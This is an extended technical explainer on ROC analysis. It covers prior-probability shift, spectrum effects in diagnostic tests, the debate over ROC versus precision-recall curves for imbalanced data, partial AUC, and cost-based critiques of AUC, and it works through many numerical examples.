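Webb and Ting's example is a golfer who plays only when free and when the weather is pleasant. The numbers here are not from their article. Suppose a classifier sees only the weather and predicts "play" on every pleasant day. Free time and good weather are independent, and at first each occurs half the time. The prior can then rise from 25% to 40% through better weather or through more free time:

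| Per 100 days | At first | Better weather | More free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of pleasant weather | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of being free | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Pleasant and free (golf) | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Pleasant but busy | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Unpleasant | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| FPR | 25/75 = 1/3 | 40/60 = 2/3 | 10/60 = 1/6 |

TPR is 1 throughout, because the golfer never plays in bad weather. If a is the chance of pleasant weather and b the chance of being free, then

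FPR = a(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

Someone who measured an FPR of 1/3 and assumed it would hold would expect 20 false alarms in 100 days at the new prior. There would actually be 40 after the change in weather and 10 after the change in free time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the classifier is no better in the first case than always predicting "no golf", and in the second it makes a quarter as many errors as that rule would.

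The golfer's habits and the classifier are the same in all three columns, and only the mix of days without golf has changed. If a researcher instead raised the prior to 40% by randomly deleting half of the days without golf, on average a third of the remaining ones would still be pleasant, so the FPR would stay at 1/3.

The FPR could also, by coincidence, stay the same after a real change. If 60% of days were pleasant and the golfer were free on two thirds of them, the prior would be 40% and the FPR would still be 1/3. But the FPR of a second classifier that predicted "play" on every free day would rise from 1/3 to 4/9, so the ROC graph as a whole would still change.

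### When the class causes the features

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted the golf example but thought it represented only one type of problem. In golf, the features (weather and free time) cause the class, but in other problems the class causes the features. The cases in those problems are a mixture of two populations, and the prior can change simply because more of the cases come from one population.

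Their first example is an infection that causes fever, coughing and weakness. As the organism spreads, more people are infected, but unless it mutates, each infected person should be as likely as before to have a fever. Suppose 80% of infected people and 10% of everyone else have one, and a doctor uses fever as the test:

| Per 1,000 people | Infected | Infected with fever | Not infected | Not infected, with fever |
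|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the epidemic | 50 | 40 | 950 | 95 |
| During the epidemic | 300 | 240 | 700 | 70 |

The test stays at (0.1, 0.8) while the prior rises from 5% to 30%.

Their second example is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes using heated vapour. When a heating element fails to get hot enough, the coating is uneven and the tube gives abnormal test readings. Ageing elements fail more often, so the share of faulty tubes rises, but the faults look the same. Fawcett and Flach concluded that such problems are "exempt" from Webb and Ting's criticisms, though they acknowledged that organisms mutate and equipment can start to fail in new ways.

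The causal direction has since become a standard guide. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) cites Fawcett and Flach for the view that, when class membership causes the features, it's appropriate to assume that only the prior has changed. Statisticians call such a change "prior probability shift" or "label shift".

The direction of causation alone doesn't guarantee that the rates will hold. If a second illness that causes fever spreads at the same time as the first, more people without the first illness will have a fever, and the doctor's FPR will rise. An ageing heating element might at first be only slightly too cool and produce faults that are harder to detect, which would lower the factory's TPR.

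Fawcett and Flach also defended using ROC graphs when the prior is fixed but not yet known. Measuring the rates first and applying the prior later works for golf as well as for infections, because only our knowledge of the prior changes. The sampled cases of each class must still be typical of the cases the classifier will be used on.

### Phone fraud and uneven growth

Fawcett and Flach conceded that the rates can change even where the class causes the features. Their example was fraud on mobile phone accounts. Legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and there may be several kinds of fraudster too. Each group uses the phone differently. If one kind of fraud grows faster than the rest, both the number of frauds and the typical fraud change.

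Suppose a detector catches 90% of fraudsters who make many calls and 50% of those who make few. With 50 of each, it catches 70 out of 100, a TPR of 0.70. If the number of frauds doubles in both groups, TPR stays at 0.70. If all 100 new frauds are of the quieter kind, the detector catches 45 + 75 = 120 out of 200, and TPR falls to 0.60. In general,

TPR = sum over subgroups of (share of the positives × TPR in that subgroup)

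and FPR is the same kind of average over the negatives.

This formula also applies to the golf example. The classifier flags every pleasant but busy day and no unpleasant ones, so its FPR is the share of non-golf days that are pleasant. Webb and Ting's two situations therefore change the rates in the same way, by changing the weights in an average. The causal direction affects how likely the weights are to change. If features cause the class, changing a feature enough to raise the prior will usually also change the mix within a class. If the class causes the features instead, the mix can stay the same when the prior changes, but only if something keeps it constant.

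Webb and Ting were right that we cannot always assume the two rates stay the same when the prior changes. Fawcett and Flach were right that a prior can change on its own, but they argued from plausible descriptions and gave no measurements from an epidemic or a factory. They asked critics of a common assumption to say how often it fails in practice, what happens when it does, and what researchers should do instead. Anyone relying on the assumption ought to answer those questions too.

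### Do sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence?

Diseases cause symptoms, so the reply to Webb and Ting should apply in medicine, which makes it a fair test of how often the assumption fails. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) examined 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies of a diagnostic test. Sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in eight, compared with about two expected by chance. Specificity tended to be lower, and the FPR therefore higher, where the disease was more common. Sensitivity showed no systematic pattern, although a modest one would be easy to miss in 23 meta-analyses.

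Leeflang and colleagues suspected that other factors, such as the mix of patients, affect prevalence and both rates together. They did not think that prevalence itself changes how a test works. They also compared studies from different places, so their results are more relevant to moving a test to another clinic than to using it in one clinic during an epidemic.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains how the mix of patients can do this. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, with a cut-off that separates the sick from the healthy. People near the cut-off are the hardest to classify. Take an invented diabetes test that is always right about clear cases, catches 70% of borderline diabetics and wrongly flags 30% of borderline healthy people:

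| Per 1,000 people | General screening | High-risk clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 800 | 400 |
| Borderline healthy | 100 | 200 |
| Borderline diabetic | 50 | 100 |
| Clearly diabetic | 50 | 300 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 40% |
| TPR | 85/100 = 0.85 | 370/400 = 0.925 |
| FPR | 30/900 = 0.03 | 60/600 = 0.10 |

The test performs the same on each kind of patient in both places, but its point on the ROC graph moves up and to the right. A researcher who saw only the two points might think the clinic had used a looser threshold. In the simulations in *The spectrum effect*, sensitivity and specificity varied by as much as 30%. The likelihood ratios changed tenfold, so the range of m in which a test is worth using also depends on the setting.

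Hospital warning systems have a similar problem. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. In Michigan Medicine's copy of the article, the researchers suggest this may be because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. If so, the main change was in the mix of patients without sepsis (the negatives). Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or general ill health.

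Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. With more than 50,000 stays per system on average, sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and a difference in the prior alone would not produce it. The study recommends that each institution validate the model on its own patients.

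### Checking whether only the prior has changed

A team with labelled cases from before and after a change can test the assumption directly. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) extends an earlier framework by Webb and others into a set of formal tests called DetectShift. To check whether the make-up of each class has changed, DetectShift runs a permutation test that shuffles the "old" and "new" tags among the positives and, separately, among the negatives.

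DetectShift measures differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The total splits into two parts:

total change = change in the prior + change within the classes

For the golfer whose weather improved, the change is 0.193 = 0.054 + 0.139. Most of it was within the classes, in the days without golf. In the fever example, the change within the classes would be zero.

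A significant result means that the features have changed within a class, but the change may not affect a particular classifier. A ROC curve depends only on the classifier's scores, so a team that cares about one classifier can run the same test on those scores alone.

For an ROC curve to hold in a second population, the features need to have the same distribution given the class in both populations. This is easy to confuse with the reverse condition. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) tests whether the outcome has the same distribution given the features. That test is useful for many purposes, but the golfer would pass it even though the FPR has doubled, because the golfer still makes the same decision given the weather and the diary.

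*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) mixes up these two conditions in its formal definition of prevalence shift, which keeps the chance of disease given the image the same. Its method, however, relies on the correct condition. It estimates how common the disease is in new, unlabelled scans, then resamples the old scans to match that prevalence. If the old and new scans then look alike, it attributes the change to prevalence. If they still differ, something about the images has changed, such as the scanner or the mix of patients.

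Without labels, a method can't tell in general whether the rates have held. On the first batch, the bank's detector flagged 42% of accounts. Suppose it now flags 54%. The prior may have doubled to 40% with the same two rates, or it may still be 20% while the FPR has risen from 0.30 to 0.45. Roschewitz and colleagues compare whole images rather than a single percentage, which rules out many such alternatives. But Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that even unlimited unlabelled data aren't enough to determine how scores are distributed within each class without an assumption about how the old and new cases are related. Assuming that only the prior has changed would be enough, but that is the assumption in doubt.

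The alternative is to label some new cases. To measure a TPR of about 0.9 to within 0.05, the bank would need about 140 known frauds. Finding that many would mean investigating 700 randomly chosen accounts if a fifth of all accounts were fraudulent, but 14,000 if only one in a hundred were. The check therefore takes the most work when positives are rare, which is also when ROC graphs are attractive.

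Knowing the subgroups can reduce the work. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the prior change by a different amount in each recorded group, such as an age group, and assumes only that cases of the same class and group look as they did before. A team could then recalculate TPR and FPR from each group's rates and the new weights. This might help a phone company that can tell its business customers from its teenagers, but it would be harder to apply to kinds of fraudster the company has never identified.

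### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a common approach is to draw one graph per class, treating that class as positive and all the others as negative. The negatives are then a mix of classes, and the mix changes whenever those classes grow at different rates.

Suppose a flu detector flags 90% of people with flu, 40% of people with a cold and 5% of healthy people. Among 100 people with flu, 100 with colds and 800 who are healthy, it wrongly flags 40 + 40 = 80 out of 900, an FPR of 0.09. In a month with 500 colds and 400 healthy people, it wrongly flags 200 + 20 = 220 out of 900, an FPR of 0.24. The share of people with flu is 10% both times, and the makeup of each class is unchanged. The problem is worse than in the two-class case because the flu graph can move even when the prior for flu does not.

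Comparing the classes two at a time avoids this, since each graph then has a single class on each side, but it can take many graphs. Giudici, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiclass ROC Curve*, studied credit ratings with nine classes, which would need 36. The areas under the 36 curves can be averaged into one number, but that average can be high even when the classifier confuses one pair of classes badly.

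Giudici and colleagues instead proposed a single curve, a weighted average of the nine one-against-the-rest curves. Each of those curves pools the other classes as negatives, so the average also depends on their proportions. The weights depend on the priors too. In the credit example, each weight is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated share of firms in that class. If the mix of ratings changed from one year to the next, the combined curve could therefore change even if none of the nine separate curves did.

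## Finding rare positives: ROC curves against precision-recall curves

People who act on a classifier's alarms want to know its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision depends on the prior as well as on the TPR and FPR. The bank's detector had the same TPR and FPR on both batches, but its precision was 0.43 on the first and 0.92 on the second. Researchers have argued for about twenty years over whether this makes ROC curves a poor choice when positives are rare.

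### How precision depends on the prior

True positives make up a share TPR × prior of all cases, and false positives make up a share FPR × (1 − prior). Therefore

precision = TPR × prior / (TPR × prior + FPR × (1 − prior))

Take a classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and apply it to 10,000 cases:

| Positives : negatives | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
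| 1:1 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1:9 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1:99 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The ratio of true to false alarms is TPR/FPR multiplied by the ratio of positives to negatives. TPR/FPR is 18 here, so the classifier raises 18 true alarms for every false one at 1:1, but only 0.18 at 1:99. To keep 95% precision at 1:99 with the same TPR, it would need an FPR 99 times lower, or about 0.0005.

For random guessing, TPR/FPR is 1 on average, so precision equals the prior, which is the proportion of positives. With a positive-to-negative ratio of 1:99, a precision of 15% is therefore about fifteen times what guessing would achieve, while a precision of 95% at 1:1 is less than twice what guessing would achieve. The AUC of random guessing is 0.5 whatever the prior.

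### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall, another name for TPR, on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A perfect classifier reaches the top right corner. Guessing gives a horizontal line at the height of the prior, so the area under it also equals the prior. Researchers usually estimate the area with average precision, which is the mean of the precision values measured at each positive in the ranked list. For Fawcett's twenty cases, average precision is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

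Fawcett's two classifiers kept the same ROC curves when the test set had ten times as many negatives, but a figure in his 2006 article shows that their precision-recall curves changed. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, pointed out that Fawcett didn't explain how the two sets of precision-recall curves are related. The formula converts the precision at each recall for one class ratio into the precision for another. Williams tested this on artificial data with 5,000 cases of each class, then cut the positives to 500. The predicted curve closely matched the observed one.

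Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that, on a single test set, a classifier's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same outcome tables, except where recall is zero. They also proved that if one classifier's curve dominates another's on either graph, meaning it is at least as high throughout, it dominates on the other graph too. The choice of graph then can't change which classifier looks better. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls dominance the only objective ranking of ROC curves and describes ranking by AUC as subjective.

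Joining points with straight lines is wrong on a precision-recall graph, though it is correct on an ROC graph. Suppose a strict threshold gives five true and five false positives out of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, and a looser one gives ten true and 30 false. Precision falls from 0.50 to 0.25 as recall rises from 0.25 to 0.50. At a recall of 0.40, a straight line gives a precision of 0.35, but eight true positives would come with 20 false ones, so the correct precision is 8/28, or 0.29. The error can be much larger. In another of Davis and Goadrich's examples, with a single point at a recall of 0.02, straight lines gave an area under the curve of 0.50 when the correct area was 0.031.

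### The complaint that ROC curves look too good

Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other. They reasoned that a large change in the number of false positives can produce only a small change in the FPR. On a cancer-detection data set, two algorithms had similar ROC curves that looked close to optimal, but their precision-recall curves showed that one algorithm was clearly better and that there was still plenty of room for improvement.

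They also showed that the two areas can rank classifiers in opposite orders. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier had an AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. A second had a higher AUC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038. The first classifier put over half of the positives near the top of the list, where most of the precision-recall area comes from.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the case at greater length. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. Two of the classifiers are especially useful for understanding the dispute. One has "good early retrieval", meaning that many positives score above nearly all the negatives, although others score low. The other has "poor early retrieval". Its positives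 mostly score high, but so do many negatives. The score distributions imply these results:

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at either ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision-recall area at 1:1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Precision-recall area at 1:10 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier considered the point (0.16, 0.5) on the second classifier's ROC curve. On the balanced data, it represents 500 true positives and 160 false positives, a precision of 76%. With ten times as many negatives, it represents 500 true positives and 1,600 false positives, and precision drops to 24%. They argued that a reader would probably think the classifier good in the first case and poor in the second, and that the ROC curve doesn't make this difference explicit.

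That fairly describes what the plot leaves out, but it doesn't show that the plot is wrong. Saito and Rehmsmeier themselves attributed the problem to "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". A reader who knows there are 10,000 negatives can multiply by 0.16 to get the number of false positives.

They then re-analysed a comparison of programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. The first test set had 819 genes and 11,060 negatives, made by shuffling the sequences of real genes. The second came from a worm's genome and had 111 genes and 13,444 negatives.

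| Program | AUC, first set | AUC, second set | Precision-recall area, first set | Precision-recall area, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |

The second set supports their argument best. RNAmicro has the highest AUC, but MiRFinder has about twice its precision-recall area. At one threshold, MiRFinder finds about a quarter of the genes, roughly 28, along with 83 false alarms, for a precision of about 25%. On the ROC graph this point is at about (0.006, 0.25), so close to the left edge that a reader could easily overlook it.

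The drop from the first set to the second is weaker evidence. Four of the five AUCs fell sharply too, so a ROC graph would also have shown a problem. The second set also had a different kind of negative, so rarity alone doesn't explain the change. Saito and Rehmsmeier described every program except MiRFinder as close to random on the second set. This is true in absolute terms, but RNAmicro's score of 0.054 is more than six times the 0.008 expected from guessing.

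### Rarity or early retrieval?

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argued that the earlier researchers had misread their own results. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with class ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC stayed the same at all three ratios, and so did the ranking, but the areas under the precision-recall curves changed drastically.

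The simulation drew each class's scores from a fixed distribution, so the AUC was bound to stay stable. This shows only that rarity by itself doesn't inflate the AUC. Rarity does make the AUC harder to estimate precisely. By the earlier formula for random scores, the standard error is about 0.006 with 5,000 cases of each class and 0.029 with 100 positives and 9,900 negatives.

Richardson and colleagues then returned to the two early-retrieval classifiers. The AUC fails to separate them because their ROC curves cross. Rarity can't be the reason, since the AUC fails on balanced data too. At an FPR of 0.01, the first catches 32% of the positives and the second catches 4%, but the second is ahead once the FPR is above about 0.28. A user who can investigate only the highest-scoring cases should prefer the first. The first also has the larger area under the precision-recall curve, and the margin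 is wider when positives are rare.

They also tested a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for a simple baseline, while the areas under their precision-recall curves were 0.74 and 0.65, respectively. The AUCs did not change when the negatives were resampled to a 1:1 ratio with the positives, so class imbalance did not cause the small gap between the AUCs.

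An AUC can still rise for an unhelpful reason, which is that somebody has added easy negatives. Fawcett's twenty cases show the difference. There are two ways to go from ten negatives to 100. One is to count each existing negative ten times, and the other is to add 90 new ones that score below every positive:

| Negatives | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Each counted ten times | 0.68 | 0.35 |
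| 90 easy ones added | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern with the antibody data and used it to explain why ecologists had reported inflated AUCs for models that predict where a species lives. Extending the map can add many places where the model easily rules the species out. They replied that the AUC then correctly reflects an easier task. This is right, but it doesn't help someone who needs the model to work on the hard cases. A high AUC on data with rare positives is a reason to check where the negatives came from.

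Precision-recall areas have the opposite weakness, because comparing them across data sets with different priors isn't fair. Subtracting the baseline doesn't help. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's data, a tenfold increase in negatives raises the lead over guessing from 0.34 to 0.42 for the classifier with good early retrieval, but lowers it from 0.24 to 0.14 for the other. Richardson and colleagues also tried dividing by the baseline and rescaling, and neither removed the effect. A better solution, which Williams mentions, is to recalculate precision from the true and false positive rates, using the same class ratio for every data set.

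### Which mistakes each area rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, asked what a developer gains under each measure by correcting a single mistake. They first wrote both areas in terms of thresholds set at the positives' own scores:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prior) × average of (FPR / share of cases flagged)

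The averages are over the positives. Apart from the prior, which is fixed for a given data set, the only difference is the division by the share flagged. Dividing by this share gives more weight to false positives near the top of the list, where the share is small.

A mistake here means a negative ranked immediately above a positive. Fawcett's list has six. Swapping any one of these pairs raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.69, because it puts one more of the 100 positive-negative pairs in the right order. Average precision rises by 0.025 if the swap is at the top of the list (the negative scored 0.70 and the positive 0.60), but by only 0.003 at the bottom (0.33 and 0.30).

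McDermott and colleagues stated as a theorem that the precision-recall area always gains more from correcting the higher-scoring mistake. This is true for most useful classifiers but not for every list, whereas the result for AUC has no exceptions. In the order − − − − + + + − +, correcting the upper mistake raises average precision by 0.0125, and correcting the lower one raises it by 0.0139. The gain from a swap is proportional to the precision at the positive's position divided by the number of cases above it. The gain therefore shrinks down the list unless precision rises quickly enough to compensate, as it does here after the four negatives at the top.

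The preference for high scores could also affect fairness. Suppose a disease is common in one group of patients and rare in another. Patients in the second group will mostly have low scores, so the corrections that raise the precision-recall area most will tend to be in the first group. McDermott and colleagues proved a version of this for the limit in which positives in one group become extremely rare. They assumed that the model's scores are perfectly calibrated for that group, which they named as one of the proof's largest limitations.

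They tested the idea on artificial data with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. In one experiment, they repeatedly corrected the mistake whose correction most improved the chosen measure. In the other, they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best result. When they optimised the AUC, both groups improved together. When they optimised the precision-recall area, the group with more positives improved more, and in the shuffling experiment the other group's AUC fell. Each group had only 100 or 200 cases, so the 1% group would have had about one or two positives. The experiments illustrate the mechanism well but give little evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

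The results on real data were mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public data sets, covering incomes, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether a high precision-recall area went with an advantage for the group with more positives, and whether this link was stronger than for a high AUC. They found no consistent pattern where the groups had similar shares of positives, but where the shares differed more, the precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in shares (a rank correlation of 0.905, p = 0.002). Eight comparisons from four data sets are a small basis for a general rule, and McDermott and colleagues called the effect mild. A team that uses the precision-recall area to choose a model for several groups should at least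 check each group's results separately.

### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is a compromise for people who care about the top of the list but want a measure that doesn't depend on the prior. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to some maximum, such as 0.1. The McClish correction, a standard adjustment, rescales it so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With a maximum of 0.1, the corrected values for the two early-retrieval classifiers are 0.71 and 0.57 at any class ratio. In the antibody comparison, the better program led by 0.02 on full AUC and by 0.07 on partial AUC.

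The analyst has to choose the maximum FPR. Richardson and colleagues recommended 0.1 for consistency with other work in their field, and suggested changing it only by factors of ten unless there was a very good reason. They also imagined a researcher with 100,000 antibody sequences and enough money to test 100. If nearly all of the sequences are negatives, an FPR of 0.1 would produce almost 10,000 false alarms, about a hundred times as many sequences as the researcher can test. A maximum of 0.001 would be closer to the researcher's needs, but estimating the area reliably would then take a large set of negatives. In Fawcett's example, which has only ten negatives, even a maximum of 0.1 covers just one horizontal step of the ROC curve.

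Van Calster and colleagues rejected partial AUC for medical models. They argued that the lowest acceptable specificity depends on the prevalence and the corresponding sensitivity, so a fixed limit has no basis in decision theory. Partial AUC also lacks the full AUC's simple meaning, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. These are good reasons not to use partial AUC to decide whether to adopt a model, but they have less force when a laboratory has a fixed budget and wants to compare several ranking programs before it knows how rare the positives will be.

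### What the advice looks like in 2026

The older advice is still common in teaching. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that ROC curves "can be misleading" when classes are imbalanced and suggests precision-recall curves instead. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives Davis and Goadrich's reason, which is that the FPR can be low even when there are many false positives.

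*VAE-Inf* (2026), a research paper on imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and adds that the abundant negatives may dominate the AUC. This is a misunderstanding, because every pair counted in the AUC contains one positive and one negative. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, each positive appears in 1% of the pairs and each negative in about 0.01%. Moving one positive from the bottom of the list to the top raises the AUC by 0.01, however many negatives there are.

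Citation habits have probably helped the advice spread. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that preferred the precision-recall area for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Davis and Goadrich were cited most often, but they had only recommended precision-recall curves and never said that the area under them was a better measure than the AUC.

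Van Calster and colleagues, who defended the AUC for rare positives, criticised the area under the precision-recall curve because it has no clear interpretation, depends on the prevalence and doesn't directly consider true negatives. But on a fixed test set, the other counts determine the number of true negatives, so a precision-recall curve contains the same information as a ROC curve and only weights it differently.

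Other recent papers disagree. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compared 20 combinations of classifier and resampling method on each of three data sets in which fewer than 3% of cases were positive. It found that even poor models had high AUCs, and advised against using the AUC as the main measure for such data. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) concluded from clinical data that the AUC is insufficient when classes are imbalanced, even after rebalancing.

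Both are right that a high AUC doesn't make a model useful. But scores bunch near 1 partly because of how AUC is scaled. An increase from 0.97 to 0.99 reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs by two thirds, from 3% to 1%.

The proposed replacements also have problems. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading* recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and true classes, and F2, an average of precision and recall weighted toward recall. In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) found that as positives become rarer, the best possible classifier under the Matthews coefficient, the F-score and similar measures has a TPR that becomes very small or even approaches zero. Someone who adopts these measures to pay more attention to rare positives may therefore end up with a classifier that misses nearly all of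 them.

### Choosing by purpose

Simple algebra shows that precision depends on the prior and the two rates do not, but the choice of plot depends on what the user will do with the results. McDermott and colleagues recommended the AUC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how people will use them, and for uses in which a missed positive is very serious. They recommended the precision-recall area for uses in which false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They did not object to reporting both. For a hospital that knows its own prior and wants to tell its staff how many alarms will be genuine, precision at the chosen threshold is more useful than either area.

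Even when the purpose is stated, people can reasonably disagree about which measure suits it. McDermott and colleagues favoured the AUC for early cancer screening, because the mistakes that matter most are sick patients with low scores. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), which tests a screening tool for a rare heart-rhythm disorder, uses average precision as its main measure, because the tool operates at the top of the ranked list. It also reports the AUC and warns against comparing average precision between data sets with different prevalence. The AUC suits a programme that can follow up many healthy people, while average precision suits one that can follow up only a few.

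## Two crossing curves with the same area: what AUC assumes about costs

Average precision and AUC each summarize a whole curve in one number, so they include thresholds that a particular user would never choose. Two invented classifiers, X and Y, show how much this can hide.

Classifier X scores half of the positives above every other case and doesn't separate the other half from the negatives. Its ROC curve goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then in a straight line to (1, 1). Classifier Y scores half of the negatives below every other case and doesn't separate the other half from the positives. Its curve goes in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then across to (1, 1). Both have an AUC of 0.75, and the curves cross at (1/3, 2/3).

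On the scale where missing every positive costs 1, a point costs 1 − TPR + m × FPR, where m is the cost slope. These are the lowest costs available on each curve:

| m | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At m = 10, X does best by flagging only the positives it scores above every negative, while Y can do no better than flagging nobody. At m = 1/10, X can do no better than flagging everybody, while Y halves that cost by not flagging the negatives it scores below every positive. Although the areas are equal, the choice between X and Y depends entirely on the prior and the error costs.

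The classifier with the higher AUC can even be the worse choice. Suppose a third curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1) and then across to (1, 1), for an AUC of 0.95. With ten negatives for every positive and equal error costs, m is 10, and every point on the sloping part of this curve costs 1, the same as "always negative". X has an AUC of only 0.75 but costs half as much.

### Something is usually known about the costs

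Adams and Hand (1999), in *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, objected that AUC combines results over every possible cost ratio, as if nothing were known about the costs. They thought such ignorance was very rare in real problems. In their experience, experts could seldom give an exact ratio but could often say, for example, that one error was between four and ten times as serious as the other. If the curves cross outside that range, an average over all ratios may favour the classifier that is worse at every ratio within it.

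Their alternative, the LC index (for "loss comparison"), starts from an expert's estimates of the lowest, highest and most likely cost ratios. These define a triangular distribution of belief that peaks at the most likely ratio. The index is the share of the triangle's area where the first classifier has the lower loss, minus the share where the second does. It is 1 if the first classifier has the lower loss over the whole range, and −1 if the second does.

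Adams and Hand tried it on four data sets, comparing neural networks, a nearest-neighbour method, and linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, two standard statistical methods:

| Data | Higher AUC | Favoured by the LC index | Size of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Neural network (0.779 against 0.778) | Quadratic | 1.00 |
| Heart disease | Linear (0.831 against 0.814) | Quadratic | 0.89 |
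| Credit card marketing | Quadratic (0.724 against 0.710) | Quadratic | 0.40 |
| Bank accounts | Linear (0.712 against 0.675) | Linear | 0.64 |

The index reversed the AUC's ranking on both medical data sets. But Adams and Hand had no real costs for those two, so they chose the ranges themselves, partly to illustrate how the index works. On the two financial data sets, where they worked out the costs with bankers, the index gave the same ranking as the AUC. The results show that a reversal can happen, but not much about how often it does. The medical test sets were also small, with 230 and 78 people, and the index doesn't measure how much lower one classifier's cost is than the other's.

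*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, compared two models with AUCs of 0.770 and 0.747. Its hypothetical team sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and loses $10 on each false alarm and $100 on each miss, which makes m 9.9. The model with the higher AUC did worse when the team could review the fewest cases.

### Hand's argument: different weights for different classifiers

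Hand (2009) made a more fundamental criticism in *Measuring classifier performance*. If AUC is read as an average loss, the average weights the cost ratios differently for each classifier.

1. Let c be the false positive's share of the two error costs added together, so c is 0.5 when they are equal. Flagging a case is worthwhile if its chance of being positive is above c. The best threshold is therefore the score at which that chance equals c.
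2. A user who doesn't know c can give a weight to each possible value and average the lowest achievable loss over all of them.
3. Each value of c has its own best threshold, so any set of weights on costs is also a set of weights on thresholds, and the reverse.
4. Suppose the weights on thresholds follow the scores, so that a range of thresholds counts in proportion to the number of cases that score within it. The average loss is then 2 × prior × (1 − prior) × (1 − AUC).

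The last step follows from the loss at a single threshold, which is

(1 − c) × prior × (1 − TPR) + c × (1 − prior) × FPR

Of the cases that score exactly at this threshold, a share c are positive and a share 1 − c are negative. Weighting by the number of cases therefore averages 1 − TPR over the negatives' scores and FPR over the positives' scores. Each average is the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive, or 1 − AUC, and each is multiplied by prior × (1 − prior). (This assumes a smooth curve with no dents. For other curves, Hand used the convex hull.)

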